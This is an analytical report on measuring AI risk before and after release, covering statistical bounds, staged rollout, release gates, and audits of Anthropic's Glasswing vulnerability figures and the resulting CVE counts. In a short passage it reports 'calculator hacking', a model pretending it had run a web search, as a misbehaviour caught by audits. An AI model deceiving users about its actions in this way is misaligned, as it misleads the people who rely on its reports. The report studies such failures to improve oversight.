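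*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, accounts for imperfect detection in its upper bound on how often unknown misbehaviour occurs. The researchers audited about 700,000 samples of GPT-5.4's public traffic for uncatalogued types of misaligned behaviour and found none. The rule of three would have given a bound of about 0.0004% for a single type. They used 0.00286%, almost seven times higher, because they assumed that the audit would reliably find a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new types. At 100 million uses a day, a misbehaviour just under that rate would still happen about 2,860 times daily.

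Even that figure depends on the audit never missing a type that appears ten times. The direct evidence for this comes from one behaviour in an earlier model, "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The audit would have found this behaviour before release, but Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited because the behaviour was fairly common.

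### Choosing the unit

Suppose the 100,000 clean uses came from 20 trusted partners, 5,000 uses each. For a fault that occurs more or less at random, such as an agent deleting the wrong file, 100,000 may be a reasonable value of n. Misuse depends much more on who the user is. A security team that behaves honestly on its first request will almost certainly behave honestly on its five-thousandth, so the later requests add little information about misuse.

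If the risk depends entirely on the user, the sample size n is the number of partners, here 20. If none of them misuses the model, the exact 95% upper bound on the misuse rate among similar users is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%, which is about one in seven. The GPT-5.6 preview had roughly 20 customers. With no misuse, the bound would fall to 1.5% with about 200 organisations and below 0.1% with about 3,000.

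Many risks fall between these extremes. For these, survey statisticians divide the sample size by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of uses per user and ρ is the correlation between uses by the same user. If m is 5,000 and ρ is only 0.01, the 100,000 uses provide about as much evidence as 2,000 independent ones, and the bound rises roughly fiftyfold, from 0.003% to 0.15%.

Some harms have no stable rate. If one person finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards and posts it online, thousands of people can use it the same afternoon. The number of uses without incident before then is almost irrelevant. The hours that skilled people have spent looking for such a prompt are a better measure of how well the safeguards have been tested.

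### Partners who differ from the public

The 13.9% applies to users similar to the partners. Vetted partners differ from the public, so the bound doesn't carry over to general release.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for such a difference. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) weight each test result by how common that kind of task will be after release, divided by how common it was in testing. If hobbyists' tasks make up 50% of public use but 5% of use in the stage, each failure on such a task counts ten times. The method works only if the evaluator knows the ratio and it has an upper limit. If criminals make up 0.1% of the public and none of the partners, the calculation divides by zero, however much data the partners provide. Paid attackers can supply some of the missing data, although nobody knows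 how closely their skill and persistence match those of real criminals.

Williams and colleagues provide some evidence on how much a milder mismatch matters. They predict a new model's behaviour by having it write the next reply in real conversations with an older model. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 when they used recent OpenAI conversations, and 2.44 when they used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. That loss of accuracy is fairly small, but both collections come from people using a general chatbot. The difference between vetted security teams and the public is probably much larger.

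### Checking the data more than once

Developers rarely wait until the end of a stage to look at the results. If an evaluator runs a standard test at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% when harm hasn't increased. It would be about 23% if each test used only new data.

Repeated checks are more dangerous when a developer uses them to approve a model for release. Suppose the developer requires a batch of 100,000 uses without a serious event, and the true rate of such events is 3 per 100,000. The model has a 5% chance of passing on any one batch. If the developer starts a new batch after each failure and releases the model after the first pass, the chance of passing within five batches is 23%. With enough batches, the model is almost certain to pass. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proves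 a general version of this result for AI systems that keep revising an answer until a checker approves it. That paper is about releasing single answers, but the same arithmetic applies to releasing models.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned checks. Five checks at 1% each keep the total risk at or below 5% but raise the bound for a clean record from 3/n to 4.6/n. This requires the evaluator to set the number of checks in advance.

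Newer methods, called anytime-valid, treat the test as a bet and let evaluators check the results as often as they like. Suppose an evaluator wants to reject the claim that events happen at a rate of at least 3 per 100,000 uses. She starts with an imaginary $1. After each use she multiplies her money by 1 + λ(0.00003 − x), where x is 1 if the use produced an event and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the size of her stake, between 0 and 1. If the claim is true, her money isn't expected to grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance that she ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. She can therefore check after every use, and stop and reject the claim as soon as she has $20.

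With λ at 0.5, she needs about 200,000 clean uses, twice as many as under the rule of three. Each event halves her money, so she needs about 46,000 more clean uses to make up for it. With λ at 1, she needs only 100,000, but one event leaves her with almost nothing. Li and colleagues avoid choosing a single stake by averaging over many stakes and starting points, so that a run of early failures doesn't ruin the test.

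The method bounds the chance that the next use will show a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. In a trial on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, this chance started at around 15% and fell slowly. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance was below 10%. The bound held throughout in 97.3% of 1,000 simulated runs, above the guaranteed 95%. However, 10% is a loose target for anything serious, and the trial treated an AI judge's failure labels as correct.

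A limit on false alarms doesn't limit missed harms. Suppose a needless pause costs $1 million and continuing with a harmful model costs $100 million. Pausing is then the cheaper choice whenever the probability of harm is above about 1%. Evaluators should therefore adjust strictly for repeated checks before widening access but much less strictly before pausing, since requiring stronger evidence for an alarm makes real harm easier to miss. For the worst events, one confirmed case should be enough to pause. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for how severe a failure is. If an extremely unlikely event could do unlimited damage, no amount of sampling can bound the expected loss.

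### What gradual exposure does well

Small stages are good at finding common failures. The table assumes 100,000 independent uses, perfect monitoring and users who resemble the public.

| True failure rate | Expected failures in the stage | Chance of seeing at least one | Failures per day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% | 10,000 |
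| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 10% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1% | 10 |

A small live stage is worth having even when a developer has good simulations. For example, Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The rate in public use was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast, and they think most of the error arose because their simulated environment differed from the real one. A live stage of 100,000 replies would have produced about 35 cases, more than enough to show that the forecast was wrong, provided that its users asked for similar things.

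Expanding in stages can also limit how many events the next stage is likely to produce. After n uses without an event, the upper bound for a next stage of k × n uses is about 3k expected events, again assuming similar users. For a tenfold expansion, that bound is about 30 events. For a jump from 100,000 total uses to 100 million a day, it is about 3,000 on the first day. A developer that can tolerate and repair 30 events therefore has a reason to expand tenfold at a time.

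The cap works only if the developer responds to events. If monitoring catches half of them and the developer stops the rollout when it notices the first one, an average of two will have happened by then, including the one it noticed, plus any that occur before staff act. An early stage is a good time to rehearse the response. Staff can plant an incident without warning, then time how long their colleagues take to notice it, find the affected accounts and switch off access.

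*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists several ways to limit exposure besides capping the number of users. A developer can restrict the share of requests that go to the new version, the tools it may use, the number of times it may call them, the data it may see, or its running time and budget. These limits matter most for agents, which can do a lot of damage in one session. The paper also warns that restoring the old version doesn't reverse what the new one has already done outside the system. For example, rollback can't unsend an email or recover a customer's only copy of a deleted file. Capping the number of users also doesn't limit the damage if one of them steals the model or releases self-spreading malware.

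Kalra and Paddock similarly conclude that test driving can't establish the safety of self-driving cars in advance. They recommend pilot studies, along with regulations designed to change as evidence comes in.

### Proposals for statistical release gates

A statistical release gate is a rule for deciding from test results whether to release a system, hold it back or investigate further. A developer can use one as an exit criterion. The idea is old in engineering, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that the application of reliability engineering and related methods to frontier AI "remains comparatively limited". *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) compares seven earlier surveys and finds that none makes release gating a main focus.

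Several proposals from 2026 differ mainly in how they handle uncertainty. *AgentAssay* (2026) allows three outcomes: deploy, block, or send to a person for review when the evidence is inconclusive or the tests cover too little. This is better than forcing a yes or no from a small sample, although it leaves the hardest cases to people who may be under pressure to ship. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* requires a new version that passes the statistical test to then run in a limited live stage, and the version becomes permanent only after meeting criteria that the developer set beforehand.

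*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) shows that a better statistical formula can't make up for small samples. The test used simulated systems, some of which had become worse by five percentage points, and samples of only 20 to 200 items. A naive rule, which compared pass rates and allowed a drop of up to three points, approved 29% to 42% of the worse systems, depending on the sample size. The statistical gate approved 22% to 35% with one setting and 30% to 44% with another, sometimes more than the naive rule. A standard calculation suggests that detecting a five-point drop four times out of five, with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 660 items for each version.

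Deployment simulation has the strongest evidence from a real product. OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it had started using the method in its safety review before release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, Williams and colleagues correctly forecast the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI's older tests with difficult prompts also cover, their forecasts were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests.

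The forecasts did less well against a simple baseline, which assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, they were better than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. The same AI graders scored both the forecasts and the real traffic, so neither set of scores would include a fault that the graders can't detect. A forecast becomes a gate only when the developer says in advance what rate would stop the release. Williams and colleagues say their estimates can inform that decision, but they don't propose a cut-off.

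## What the developer's own figures show

Most of what the public knows about Glasswing's results comes from Anthropic. Its figures are self-reported operational data, which a developer or its partners collect and publish about their own use, findings, misuse or incidents. Anthropic published the first results on 22 May 2026, six weeks after the launch, along with a dashboard of totals and a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. In November, VulnCheck used that ledger to argue in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the project looks like a failure. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides count different things and use different denominators.

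### The open-source figures in May

By May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 (28%) of those 6,202. Of these, they found 1,587 (90.6%) to be valid and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75.

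Of the assessed candidates that the model had rated serious, 90.6% were real, and 62.4% were both real and as serious as the model had claimed. These percentages don't cover another 4,450 candidates rated serious that nobody had assessed.

Anthropic nevertheless applied the 62.4% confirmation rate to all 6,202 candidates and projected nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. This projection is right only if the assessed candidates were typical. If reviewers started with the most convincing ones and the rest are confirmed half as often, the total would be closer to 2,500.

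The later numbers aren't subsets of the earlier ones, so dividing 530 by 1,094 wouldn't give a valid reporting rate. Some maintainers ask for reports without waiting for a review. Anthropic had sent out 1,129 of these, and the 530 includes 175 of them that only the model had rated high or critical. Another 827 confirmed serious flaws were waiting to go out. Together, 530 and 827 make 1,357, which is 263 more than the 1,094 that reviewers had confirmed. The 175 unreviewed reports explain part of the difference, and the other 88 are probably flaws that the model had rated medium or low and a reviewer moved up.

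Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530 reported flaws. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a finder publishes. Some maintainers patch without announcing it, so Anthropic has to use Claude to look for those patches. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also said that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Because 86% of the reported flaws were still open, that average probably covers only the ones that maintainers fixed quickly.

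*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, gives the dashboard's figures for the same day, covering every level of severity. Anthropic had "disclosed" 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97. "Disclosed" here means that Anthropic had told the maintainers privately, though many readers would take it to mean that the flaws were public. The figures don't account for more than 700 other scanned projects. The scans may have found no flaws in some of these, and others may have been waiting for a reviewer.

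### What partners reported

The best-known figure from May is more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in the software of Glasswing's roughly 50 partners. Anthropic first attributes these to "we and our approximately 50 partners" and later to the partners alone, so it is unclear whether the total includes the 6,202 open-source candidates. If it does, the partners may have found only about 4,000. The total probably excludes them, because Anthropic says that most partners found hundreds of flaws each and treats the open-source flaws as additional.

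Anthropic published a funnel for the open-source projects but not for the partners. It didn't say how many candidates the model produced for the partners, who checked them, what share were valid or how many the partners fixed. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Its team considers the false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic's update doesn't include the rate.

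Mozilla's result is more informative because it counts repairs. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But the comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect, since Mozilla may also have searched longer or looked at more code the second time.

SecurityWeek also reports that Mythos helped Palo Alto Networks find dozens of flaws and that several participants had disclosed good results. Partners with poor results had less reason to publish them, so these cases are weak evidence of how the typical partner fared.

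Partners have a sound reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret, but it doesn't apply to totals, since an attacker gains nothing from learning that a company confirmed 300 flaws and fixed 200. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it. His complaint is strongest for the partner figures, because outsiders can later check some of the claims about open-source flaws against the ledger.

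One figure in the May update complicates the case for restricted access. Business customers had used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7, through a tool called Claude Security, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these customers were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The update doesn't give the flaws' severities, so most may be minor. But the contrast with 97 open-source patches suggests that how fast a flaw gets fixed depends heavily on who owns the code, perhaps more than on which model found it.

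### The ledger in November

Each ledger entry begins as a hash of the finding's details, like the hashes Anthropic published at the Glasswing launch. Once the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the details and anyone can check them against the hash. A match shows that Anthropic hasn't altered the details since publishing the hash, but not that the flaw is real or that the ledger is complete. The date next to the hash is weaker evidence, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash.

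VulnCheck counted 7,349 entries in the ledger after the 2 November update, while Anthropic claimed a total of 37,966 candidates. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) gives the full breakdown. The percentages below are recomputed from the counts.

| Status in the ledger | Entries | Share of 37,966 candidates | Share of 7,349 entries | Share of the 5,276 left after removing duplicates and withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
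| Duplicate | 1,654 | 4.4% | 22.5% | n/a |
| Withdrawn | 419 | 1.1% | 5.7% | n/a |
| Reported to maintainer, not marked fixed | 4,866 | 12.8% | 66.2% | 92.2% |
| Awaiting disclosure to maintainer | 193 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Marked fixed | 217 | 0.57% | 3.0% | 4.1% |

Infosecurity Magazine mixed up the denominators. It describes 4,866 as almost 13% of 5,276, when the correct figure is 92%, and 217 as less than 0.5% of all claimed findings, when the correct figure is 0.57%. The magazine also describes the 5,276 as validated, although Anthropic had sent most of its reports to maintainers without an independent check.

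VulnCheck's headline comparison, 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, shows what share of all candidates has been fixed. Most of those findings never reached a maintainer, so an assessment of how maintainers respond to reports should divide fixes by the number of reports instead.

The number of flaws that maintainers fixed is also in doubt. On the same day, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard listed 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or 12.4%. The ledger's reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, close to the dashboard's total for reported flaws, but the two sources' counts of fixed flaws differ by a factor of nearly three.

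The gap already existed in September, when VulnCheck's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. By November, the number of fixes had risen by 208 on the dashboard and by 15 in the ledger, and VulnCheck quotes the ledger's figure.

A reporting delay could explain only some of this, even if the ledger doesn't mark a flaw as fixed until its disclosure window closes. Anthropic's convention is to publish around 45 days after a patch, and 55 days passed between Garrity's post and the November update, so most of the 421 should have appeared by then. Anthropic's glossary doesn't explain the difference.

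The larger figure of 629 is more plausible because VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by searching CVE records, advisories and Linux kernel changes. CVEs usually appear once a fix exists. Some of those flaws may be unrelated to Glasswing, but 217 still looks like an undercount and is best quoted alongside 629.

VulnCheck has a commercial interest here. It sells information about vulnerabilities, including its own catalogue of exploited flaws, and benefits if customers conclude that an AI company's numbers need independent tracking. On the other hand, it publishes its list of CVEs so that others can check it, and its counts mostly hold up. (It does give 1,654 duplicates in its text and 1,670 in its table.)

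VulnCheck's interpretations are less reliable. It says the 442 CVEs are only about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026, and that attackers have exploited just two of them. The 0.5% figure omits flaws that partners found in their own products and credited to their own staff. The low number of exploited flaws could mean that the flaws are of little use to attackers, as VulnCheck suggests, or that maintainers fixed them in time. Many are also too recent for anyone to know which explanation is right.

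**The ledger covers only open-source software**, including some that partners maintain. For example, Anthropic lists three CVEs in ClamAV, an antivirus program from the Glasswing partner Cisco. A flaw that Cisco found in its own closed-source software would not appear. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy also covers closed-source software whose owner has authorised the research, but the public totals leave it out. So even a perfect ledger couldn't confirm or refute the claim of 10,000 flaws.

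### What a true positive is

Anthropic gives a true-positive rate of 94.2% for November. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they had reviewed, which were 17% of the total. The rate does not cover the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the rate as the share of firm-reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real, "including duplicates and 'won't fix' findings". A "won't fix" finding is a real bug that the maintainer will probably leave unfixed, perhaps because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic includes these because it has to rely on the firms' judgement until maintainers respond. It calls the number of patches a more reliable but slower sign of impact.

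Counting duplicates as true positives can raise the true-positive rate without improving security, because a duplicate describes a real flaw that another report already covers. Suppose a firm reviews 100 reports and finds that 90 are real, but 30 of those 90 duplicate others in the batch. The true-positive rate is 90%, and the maintainers have 60 flaws to fix. If the model then produces 50 more reports of the same flaws, the rate rises to 93%, but the number of flaws to fix is still 60.

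VulnCheck finds it strange that Anthropic's rate rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% while duplicates piled up. Under this definition, duplicates don't lower the rate, and most of those in the ledger were probably never counted in it anyway. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers, but by November its count of direct reports was 3,225. Anthropic explains that it had found many duplicates among its reported findings and stopped counting them. The drop of roughly 1,700 is close to the number of duplicates in the ledger, which suggests that most of them had already gone to volunteers without any firm reviewing them.

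In Anthropic's ledger, a "duplicate" is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so VulnCheck is also wrong to present the duplicates as evidence that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in a queue. If a flaw was already known elsewhere, Anthropic may mark the entry as withdrawn, a label it also uses when an edit to the details produces a new hash. The 419 withdrawals are therefore a mixture of mistakes, known flaws and bookkeeping changes.

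Other people sometimes find and fix flaws before Anthropic reports them. In September Garrity found 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic's report. VulnCheck had already described an OpenSSL flaw that a company called AISLE found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic counts only patches that land after its report, which excludes such cases, but it would still count a patch that a maintainer wrote a week after the report because somebody else had reported the same flaw.

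Even CVEs don't correspond one-to-one with flaws. In the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, one advisory covers three of Anthropic's findings, and one of those findings has two CVEs, so counting findings, advisories and CVEs would give three different totals for the same repair work.

Severity ratings have a similar problem. Anthropic reports that Claude and the outside firms gave exactly the same rating to 88.0% of 1,868 findings. Of the findings in that group that Claude rated high or critical, the firms also rated 96% high or critical. The comparable figure in May was 69% of the valid findings. Claude may have improved, but the 1,868 include only findings that were entered in the ledger. Because Anthropic gives priority to reporting serious flaws, a finding that a firm downgrades is less likely to be entered, so the group will tend to overrepresent cases where Claude and the firm agreed.

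Maintainers agree with Claude much less. Garrity reported in September that, among findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic points out that maintainers apply their own rules, which Claude doesn't know. That is a fair explanation, but those rules reflect how people actually use the software. The sample is also selective, since maintainers' ratings usually exist only where somebody published an advisory.

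### The curl reports

The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program that runs on phones, cars and servers, have published their verdicts on Anthropic's findings in unusual detail. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), published in May, describes the first scan, which reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug.

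Curl joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner in late October. The service sends unreviewed reports to open-source projects that opt in, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026). On 5 November, curl received 45 vulnerability reports at once. VulnCheck's analysis four days later covered the 34 that curl had made public: 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were awaiting a decision. The press account describes all 34 as analysed, which gives a rejection rate of 56%. Curl had decided only 25 of them, so the rate among decided reports at that point was 76%.

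The final result was worse. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counts five vulnerabilities among the 45, all of low severity. Another 36 were "just bugs", three weren't bugs at all, and following the advice in the remaining one would have created the flaw it described.

Yet 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem. Anthropic switches between "real bug" and "real vulnerability" when it describes its review process. The curl reports would score 91% if the standard is a real bug, close to Anthropic's 94.2%, but only 11% if it is a real vulnerability. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they label far too many problems as vulnerabilities.

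Curl's 11% isn't a good estimate for other projects. According to SecurityWeek, other AI tools had already helped find 200 to 300 issues in curl before the first Mythos scan, so the easiest flaws to find were probably gone. Curl had also recently raised its threshold for calling a flaw a low-severity vulnerability. Anthropic's analysis rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity and the other as medium, so it had not oversold them as dangerous. Stenberg's count still matters because he and his colleagues have to maintain the code, and nobody paid them to confirm the findings.

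### The human bottleneck

Anthropic attributes the slow progress to a shortage of people. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in October the company said it had found more than 29,000 candidates, had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". That statement came before VulnCheck's November analysis, and Anthropic had not answered the magazine's request for comment on the analysis when the article appeared.

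The totals partly support the explanation. The number of candidates grew by almost 9,000 in the 25 days to 2 November, by which time firms had reviewed only 6,376 in total. At that pace, the backlog of unreviewed candidates would keep growing.

But flaws also pile up after validation. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers. Some of the remaining 4,147 didn't need reporting because they were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says it is holding many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity to report them. Maintainers had acknowledged 71% of the reports they received and patched 12%. Hiring more validators would mostly add to the confirmed flaws waiting to be reported or patched.

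By November, Anthropic's first reason for the low number of patches also no longer applied, because 164 days had passed since the May update, well over the 90-day window. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by May, 61% of those 1,596 reports would still have no recorded patch. Some of the reports were surely duplicates or false positives that needed no patch, so the share of real flaws still open may be lower. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how many of each month's reports had led to a patch after 30, 90 and 180 days.

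OSS Scanner avoids the bottleneck by leaving validation to the maintainers. That may suit a well-staffed project that wants to see every finding. At curl, Stenberg spread the 45 reports over several days to spare his team, and eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote. He says it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. If Anthropic judged Glasswing by the number of flaws it reports, the scanner would look like an immediate success regardless of its effect on the software.

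The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that evaluators should look at the health of open-source projects as well as counts of flaws. It suggests indicators such as whether a project has maintainers from several organisations and uses automated security tools. These measures are indirect, but they would show which projects can handle many reports at once, such as 45 in a morning.

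### What Anthropic leaves out and what only it can see

The public ledger stayed unchanged from its launch in May until around the end of August, although Glasswing expanded in June. For most of the summer, outsiders had no new ledger data to judge whether the larger group was achieving more. At the end of November, the latest totals in the press were still those of 2 November.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high and critical flaws from January 2027. This shorter period would make more findings public sooner, even if maintainers worked no faster, so an evaluator should adjust for the change when comparing the ledger's totals before and after it.

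The figure of 18,000 internal issues in that headline is hard to interpret without the total number of issues, their severity or a standard for what counts as one. It could reflect a thorough clean-up or a small part of a much larger problem, and no outsider can inspect the systems to find out.

Failures are the hardest thing to find in these figures. Anthropic's dashboard has no total for scans that found nothing or for partners that gave up on the model. When Anthropic withdraws a finding before publishing its details, the public sees only a hash and a date. Most importantly, no figure counts the serious flaws that the model missed in software it had searched. The true-positive rate doesn't measure these misses, because a model that made one correct report and missed a hundred other flaws would score 100%.

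The dashboard also stops at the patch and doesn't track installation, so its totals are all measures of performance.

Public records alone would show much less. When VulnCheck searched for CVEs in April, shortly after the launch, it found 75 that mentioned Anthropic, 40 that credited its researchers and only one explicitly attributed to Glasswing. Anthropic was already claiming thousands of serious flaws. Exaggeration or a backlog of unreported findings could explain the difference, and only Anthropic had the records to tell which. Anthropic can see candidate flaws months before they become CVEs, how long each one waits, and which reports maintainers never answer. It can also see attempts to misuse its hosted models, which do not appear in a public list of software flaws.

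Some of what Anthropic has published is unflattering. It reports a steep drop from candidates to patches and warns that its direct reports may contain false positives. In November it lowered three of its totals and explained why. A developer has little reason to invent numbers like these, so they deserve more trust than the partners' figure of 10,000. VulnCheck could criticise the open-source work in such detail only because Anthropic published a ledger. The partners have published far less about their results and have drawn far less criticism.

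## Comparing firms with and without access

Even a complete ledger couldn't show how many flaws Glasswing's partners would have found without Mythos Preview. Estimating that requires a comparison with firms that never had the model. Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, makes this comparison in a November 2026 working paper, using public CVE records instead of Anthropic's own figures. Firms with access published more than twice as many flaws as the comparison predicts, and attackers exploited a smaller share of them. The first result holds up fairly well, though other AI tools may account for part of it. The second is mostly a result of the first, because publishing more flaws lowers the share exploited even if the number exploited stays the same.

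### The method

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group given access with the change over the same period in a group without it. Suppose a firm publishes 20 flaws a month before it gets a model and 60 a month afterwards, while a firm without the model goes from 5 to 6. The second firm's disclosures grew by 20% without the model. If the first firm's would have grown at the same rate without access, it would have published 24 a month, so access multiplied its disclosures by 60/24, or 2.5, rather than the factor of 3 given by a simple before-and-after comparison.

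The comparison's weak point is its assumption that both firms would have grown at the same rate without the model. The researcher has to argue for this assumption because nobody can observe what the first firm would have published without it.

Mosk makes this comparison for 280 firms at once with a regression:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a given month, and the added 1 keeps the logarithm defined when there were none. The firm effect absorbs lasting differences such as size, and the month effect absorbs anything that changes disclosures by the same proportion at every firm. β is the extra change at firms with access, and e^β expresses it as a multiplier. In the example, ignoring the added 1, β is 0.92 because e^0.92 is about 2.5.

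The 13 firms with access are the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined on 19 May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic has barred majority Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could join Glasswing at any stage.

The records cover all 176,384 CVEs published from January 2024 to October 2026, plus 720 entries that appear only in China's national database. The main estimates use the six months before the launch and the six months starting in April. Each flaw counts towards the firm whose product contains it, so a flaw that Google's researchers find in an Apple product counts as Apple's.

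### How much disclosures rose

The main estimate of β is 0.784, which corresponds to a multiplier of 2.19. The standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved the estimate, is 0.206. Taking about two standard errors either side of β gives a 95% range for the multiplier of roughly 1.5 to 3.3. For a firm that published 29 flaws a month before the launch, the main estimate implies about 36 more a month.

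The table gives Mosk's main estimates and checks. The multipliers are e^β.

| Comparison | β (standard error) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws, against Chinese firms | 0.784 (0.206) | 2.19 |
| Same, weighted towards firms that publish more (Poisson regression) | 1.136 (0.294) | 3.11 |
| High-impact flaws only | 0.919 (0.209) | 2.51 |
| Flaws exploitable remotely without credentials | 0.747 (0.187) | 2.11 |
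| From January 2024, with a separate trend for Glasswing firms | 0.687 (0.208) | 1.99 |
| With a separate term for the period from February 2026 | 0.486 (0.235) | 1.63 |
| Against Chinese and Russian firms | 0.785 (0.206) | 2.19 |
| Against 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | 0.339 (0.199) | 1.40 |
| Placebo: pretend access began a year earlier | −0.034 (0.102) | 0.97 |

The first two rows differ because the main regression gives every firm equal weight. Google published 70 flaws a month before the launch and 671 a month after June, while Microsoft rose from about 100 to 592. The Linux Foundation's count barely changed, and JPMorganChase published none. The Poisson regression gives larger publishers more weight, and its estimate is closer to the change in the total.

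With only 13 firms, ordinary standard errors can understate the uncertainty, so Mosk calculates it in twelve ways. Eleven of them rule out an effect of zero. The twelfth gives a range from −0.20 to 1.08, which includes zero, but also a p-value close to zero, and the two are hard to reconcile. Leaving out any one firm changes the estimate little, with results ranging from 0.691 without Google to 0.872 without the Linux Foundation.

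The extra flaws don't look trivial. High-impact flaws, which score above the median CVE for the damage they allow, rose by about 150%. Memory errors are the easiest kind for an AI model to confirm, because they often crash the program. Yet weaknesses that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing authorisation check, also roughly doubled (0.720, standard error 0.226).

The rise in CVEs is unlikely to have come from partners clearing out old reports. If it had, vendors would have reserved many of the new CVEs' identifiers long before publication. The number of CVEs published more than 90 days after reservation hardly changed (0.063, standard error 0.180), and the median wait fell from 75 days to 22. Those 22 days may understate the time since discovery, because a vendor can wait to reserve an identifier until it has a fix.

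### Whether access caused the rise

Anthropic chose which firms got access, and they include some of the world's largest software producers. The firm effect removes the difference in size but not any difference in how fast the firms were already growing. The placebo test is reassuring about growth, because Glasswing firms didn't pull ahead of Chinese firms in spring 2025, but it can't rule out another cause that first appeared in spring 2026.

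The two groups may already have been on different trends in the months just before the launch. Relative to February 2026, the gap between them in earlier months ranged from −0.48 to 0.03. Chance could explain this (p = 0.19), but −0.48 is more than half the size of the main estimate, so the test could easily have missed a real trend. When Mosk lets the Glasswing firms follow their own trend from 2024, they grow about 1.8% a month faster than the others, and the multiplier falls to 1.99.

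The launch partners' early use of the model biases the result in the other direction, because the main regression counts March as a month without access. That raises the baseline and makes the effect look smaller.

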